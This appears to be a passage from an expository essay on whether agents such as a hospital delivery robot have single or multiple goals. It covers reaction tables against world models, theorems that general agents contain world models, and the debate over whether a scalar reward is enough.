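If the robot pursues its goals one at a time, its current goal can explain why it leaves the same junction by different corridors at noon and at two o'clock, which a fixed goal cannot explain. The triangle that changed balloons was hard to predict with a single goal for the same reason. A sceptic could say the robot has only one objective, to make as many deliveries as possible without running flat. This description works if the robot recharges when that objective requires it. If it always leaves for the charger at 20%, even when it is one door from a ward and could easily finish the delivery, the description with two goals predicts its behaviour better.

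When the goal comes from outside the system, a mechanical description can include it as one more input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) contrasts agents that receive an explicit label for their task with agents that have only their own experience. An agent without a label has to keep any information about its task in memory, so it can be mistaken about what the task is.

### Tables and models

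A planner could instead store where each move leads from each place. If a move always has the same result, this model has 400 transitions, whatever the destination. The reaction table has fewer entries for up to three destinations, and the model has fewer from five onwards. But the model's entries are larger, because naming one of 100 places takes about 6.6 bits and naming one of four moves takes 2. The table therefore needs 200 bits per destination and the model needs about 2,660 in total, so the model takes fewer bits from 14 destinations onwards.

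This count is only an illustration. It leaves out the planner's code and the computation that planning takes. The robot can look up a move in the table in one step, but it has to search the model for each new destination. If moves have uncertain results, a full model could need 99 probabilities for each place and move, or 39,600 numbers, more than the table for all 100 destinations. A model is easier to correct, though. If someone locks a door, only a few transitions change, but whoever maintains the table has to check all 10,000 entries.

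Regularities can also make the table much shorter. If the 100 places form an open grid, the rule "go north or south until level with the destination, then east or west" gives a shortest route to every one of them. The rule only compares two pairs of numbers, so it fails Bennett's unity condition even though it covers 100 goals. With walls in the way, it would need exceptions that depend on both the wall and the destination, and a model would become more useful.

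### A theorem about agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can handle a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices. This holds regardless of how the agent works or how it was trained.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the full state and get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of them is the overall goal's depth, *n*. For example, "collect the sample, take it to the laboratory, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. If a goal can be met by alternative sequences,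 its depth is the length of the longest one.

The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible chance of success is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.4. The theorem requires the agent to come this close to the best possible chance for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

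The proof relies on either-or choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to find this figure from the robot's behaviour. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: it turns left first and the door then opens at most *r* times in ten pushes, or it turns right first and the door then opens more than *r* times. The robot can't influence the door, so it does best by choosing the likelier alternative. When *r* is 6, the door has a 0.65 probability of opening more than 6 times, so the robot turns right. When *r* is 7, the door has a 0.62 probability of opening at most 7 times, so the robot turns left. The observer can work out from this switch that the door opens on between about 64% and 74% of pushes.

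More pushes would narrow the range. A less competent robot, with a δ of 0.5, could switch one step early or late, so its choices would reveal less. By repeating the procedure for every transition, the observer gets a model of the whole environment. If *P* is a true transition probability and *P̂* is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Even with a δ of 0.9, it is at most 0.065 at a depth of 1,001. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.001, an agent with a δ of 0.1 at a depth of 101 could be wrong by nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability.

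Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goal depends only on the result of its next action. It can choose perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to achieve that goal. An observer who sees it choose one door over another can't tell whether the doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

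Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous reaction table that covered every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, and an observer could work out the door's probability from the table's entries. But no single entry would store that probability, so nobody could change this supposed belief without rewriting much of the table.

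They also warn that testing for a model by editing an agent's internal representations risks circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly already assumes that it has a causal model. This would be a problem for a proof that agents must have models, but it matters less for independent variation, where the judge doesn't assume that the agent will adapt and where the robot with the one-line rule, for instance, failed to do so.

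### Why one goal does not require a model

The observer learns much less from a system with a single either-or goal. If she asks only about *r* = 7 and the robot turns left, she can conclude only that the door opens less than about 74% of the time. A system with one goal may never have to make the other choices that would narrow the range.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for one reward reveals about the environment. They assume that the observer initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely, and that the reward is a non-constant function of the state. With *N* states and *m* actions, learning the best policy gives the observer exactly *N* log₂ *m* bits. In the hospital example this is 200 bits, the size of the reaction table for one goal.

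The proof uses a symmetry among the 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies for the hospital. Swapping the effects of two moves in one place would also swap those moves in the best policy, so each policy is best in an equal share of possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but one part in 4¹⁰⁰ of those environments. That is a lot of information, but the exact transition probabilities would take infinitely many bits to write down.

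A system with one goal can still have a model. A planner that only drives to the charger may store the whole map, and its designer has good reason to include the map if corridors often close. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in which an agent must have a causal model because it copes with many changes to its environment, not because it has many goals.

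For example, an observer can work out what the robot at the fork believes by changing its circumstances while its goal of short trips stays the same. Suppose the observer varies the length of the right corridor after the sensor reads "blocked". If the robot turns right when that corridor takes less than 7 minutes and left when it takes more, it must expect the left corridor to take 7 minutes. That expected time is 2 + 10*p*, so the robot is acting on a probability of 0.5.

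### Criticism and extensions

Harwood and colleagues fairly criticise the goals in the 2025 theorem as unnatural, since people rarely want things like a door opening at most seven times in ten. The requirement that one failure rate hold for every goal is open to a more damaging criticism. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that chooses by the current state alone will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. The proof doesn't cover agents with memory, which have an obvious advantage on goals that involve counting. But agents more generally can know the steps they rely on very well and be wrong about everything else.

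Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. For the door, with a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101, their bound on the error is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the original bound. However, part of their bound does not shrink with depth, so it never falls below 0.026. At a depth of 1,001, the original bound is tighter. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a transition the tester already understands but can't discover an unknown one.

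Other work relaxes the original assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low average failure rate and allows agents to randomise. It shows that if part of the state is hidden, an agent that bets well on future observations needs a memory that separates histories with clearly different predictions. In the tiger game, for example, the agent must distinguish two sounds on the left from one on each side. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that randomise, provided the failure rate is below one half, and shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

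The model need not cover the whole world. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that any agent achieving a set of general-purpose aims must have a partial model. For example, a robot arm that can pick up any uncovered block, whether to build a tower or clear the table, must be able to predict what happens when it picks one up, but it may be unable to predict what happens when it pushes the table.

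### Whether several objectives are really several

Engineers often combine a system's goals by giving each a weight. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) points out that, if the weights are fixed, learning from several rewards this way is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with their weighted sum as the only reward. But some choices do not match any weighted sum. Suppose a robot has three routes to a ward, each scored out of 10 for speed and quiet.

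| Route | Speed | Quiet | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Service corridor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Garden | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

If the weight on speed is *w* and the weight on quiet is 1 − *w*, the lobby scores 10*w*, the garden scores 10(1 − *w*) and the service corridor always scores 4. At least one of the lobby and the garden scores 5 or more, so no weights will make the robot use the service corridor. A robot that maximises the lower of the speed and quiet scores on each trip will use it every time.

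That robot still has a single objective, because the lower score is one number. But the engineer must specify whether to take the lower score on each trip or the lower of the two average scores over many trips. Choosing between the lobby and the garden by coin toss averages 5 for both speed and quiet, which is better than 4.

A reward may be unable to express even what sounds like a single goal. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors and may keep to either side, as long as it uses the same side in both. Its reward at each step depends only on its current corridor and side. Left must earn more than right in the second corridor for left–left to beat left–right, but right must earn more than left there for right–right to beat right–left. No reward can meet both requirements unless it also depends on a record of which side the robot used first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021)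 shows that tasks of this kind exist and gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether a reward can express a given task.

Strict priorities cause a different problem. Suppose a hospital wants the robot never to accept any extra risk of injury to save time. If an engineer counts an injury as a million minutes, the robot will take a shortcut that saves a minute and adds a one-in-two-million risk of injury. With a larger weight, the robot will still trade safety for a minute, but only at a lower risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which preferences need a reward with two parts, where the second matters only if the first is tied. In a program that distinguishes only finitely many levels of risk, though, a large enough weight has the same effect as strict priority. Even without such a weight, the hospital has one fixed ranking of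 outcomes, so adding a second number does not necessarily add a second goal in the sense that matters for prediction.

### Whether one reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward, by which they meant a single number at each step. They said this number could represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for handling several objectives as solutions to special cases.

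Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They cite strict priorities and choices like the service corridor as preferences that a weighted sum can't capture. They also argue that evolution optimises for reproductive fitness alone, but the animals it produces have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait hours or days, they conclude that one signal could not combine the two. This last argument is weak, because a single score could give pain a heavy weight immediately and increase the weight on hunger as the hours pass.

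*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which a reward can represent a set of preferences, without confirming or rejecting the idea that reward can express every goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises these conditions as the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are the standard conditions for representing preferences by expected utility, and a fifth condition called temporal γ-indifference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that these conditions rule out goals that nobody can compare, such as when a hospital ranks neither privacy nor speed above the other but does not consider them equal either.

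If a goal means only a desired pattern of behaviour, a single reward can nearly always express it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that any deterministic policy without memory can be expressed by a reward for following it, though this reward is as uninformative as the points for obeying the rule at the fork.

These results support Vamplew and colleagues on what a reward can represent. Silver and colleagues' main claim is about the abilities that maximising a reward can produce, and the results do not refute it. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could be enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation.

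The best argument for explaining such systems in terms of beliefs and goals concerns goals that change. Suppose a hospital robot has learned that the left corridor scores 6 for speed and 2 for quiet, and the right corridor scores 3 and 7. With equal weights, the totals are 8 and 10, so it goes right. If the hospital then makes speed count three times as much, the totals become 20 and 16, and the robot can go left at once. A robot that had stored only the totals of 8 and 10 would have to learn again from new rewards. The separate scores work as beliefs about the corridors and the weights work as the goal, so someone assessing the robot can change either one and predict the result. On longer tasks the robot would need to learn more, because a corridor's score depends on what the robot does afterwards, and that may change with the weights too.
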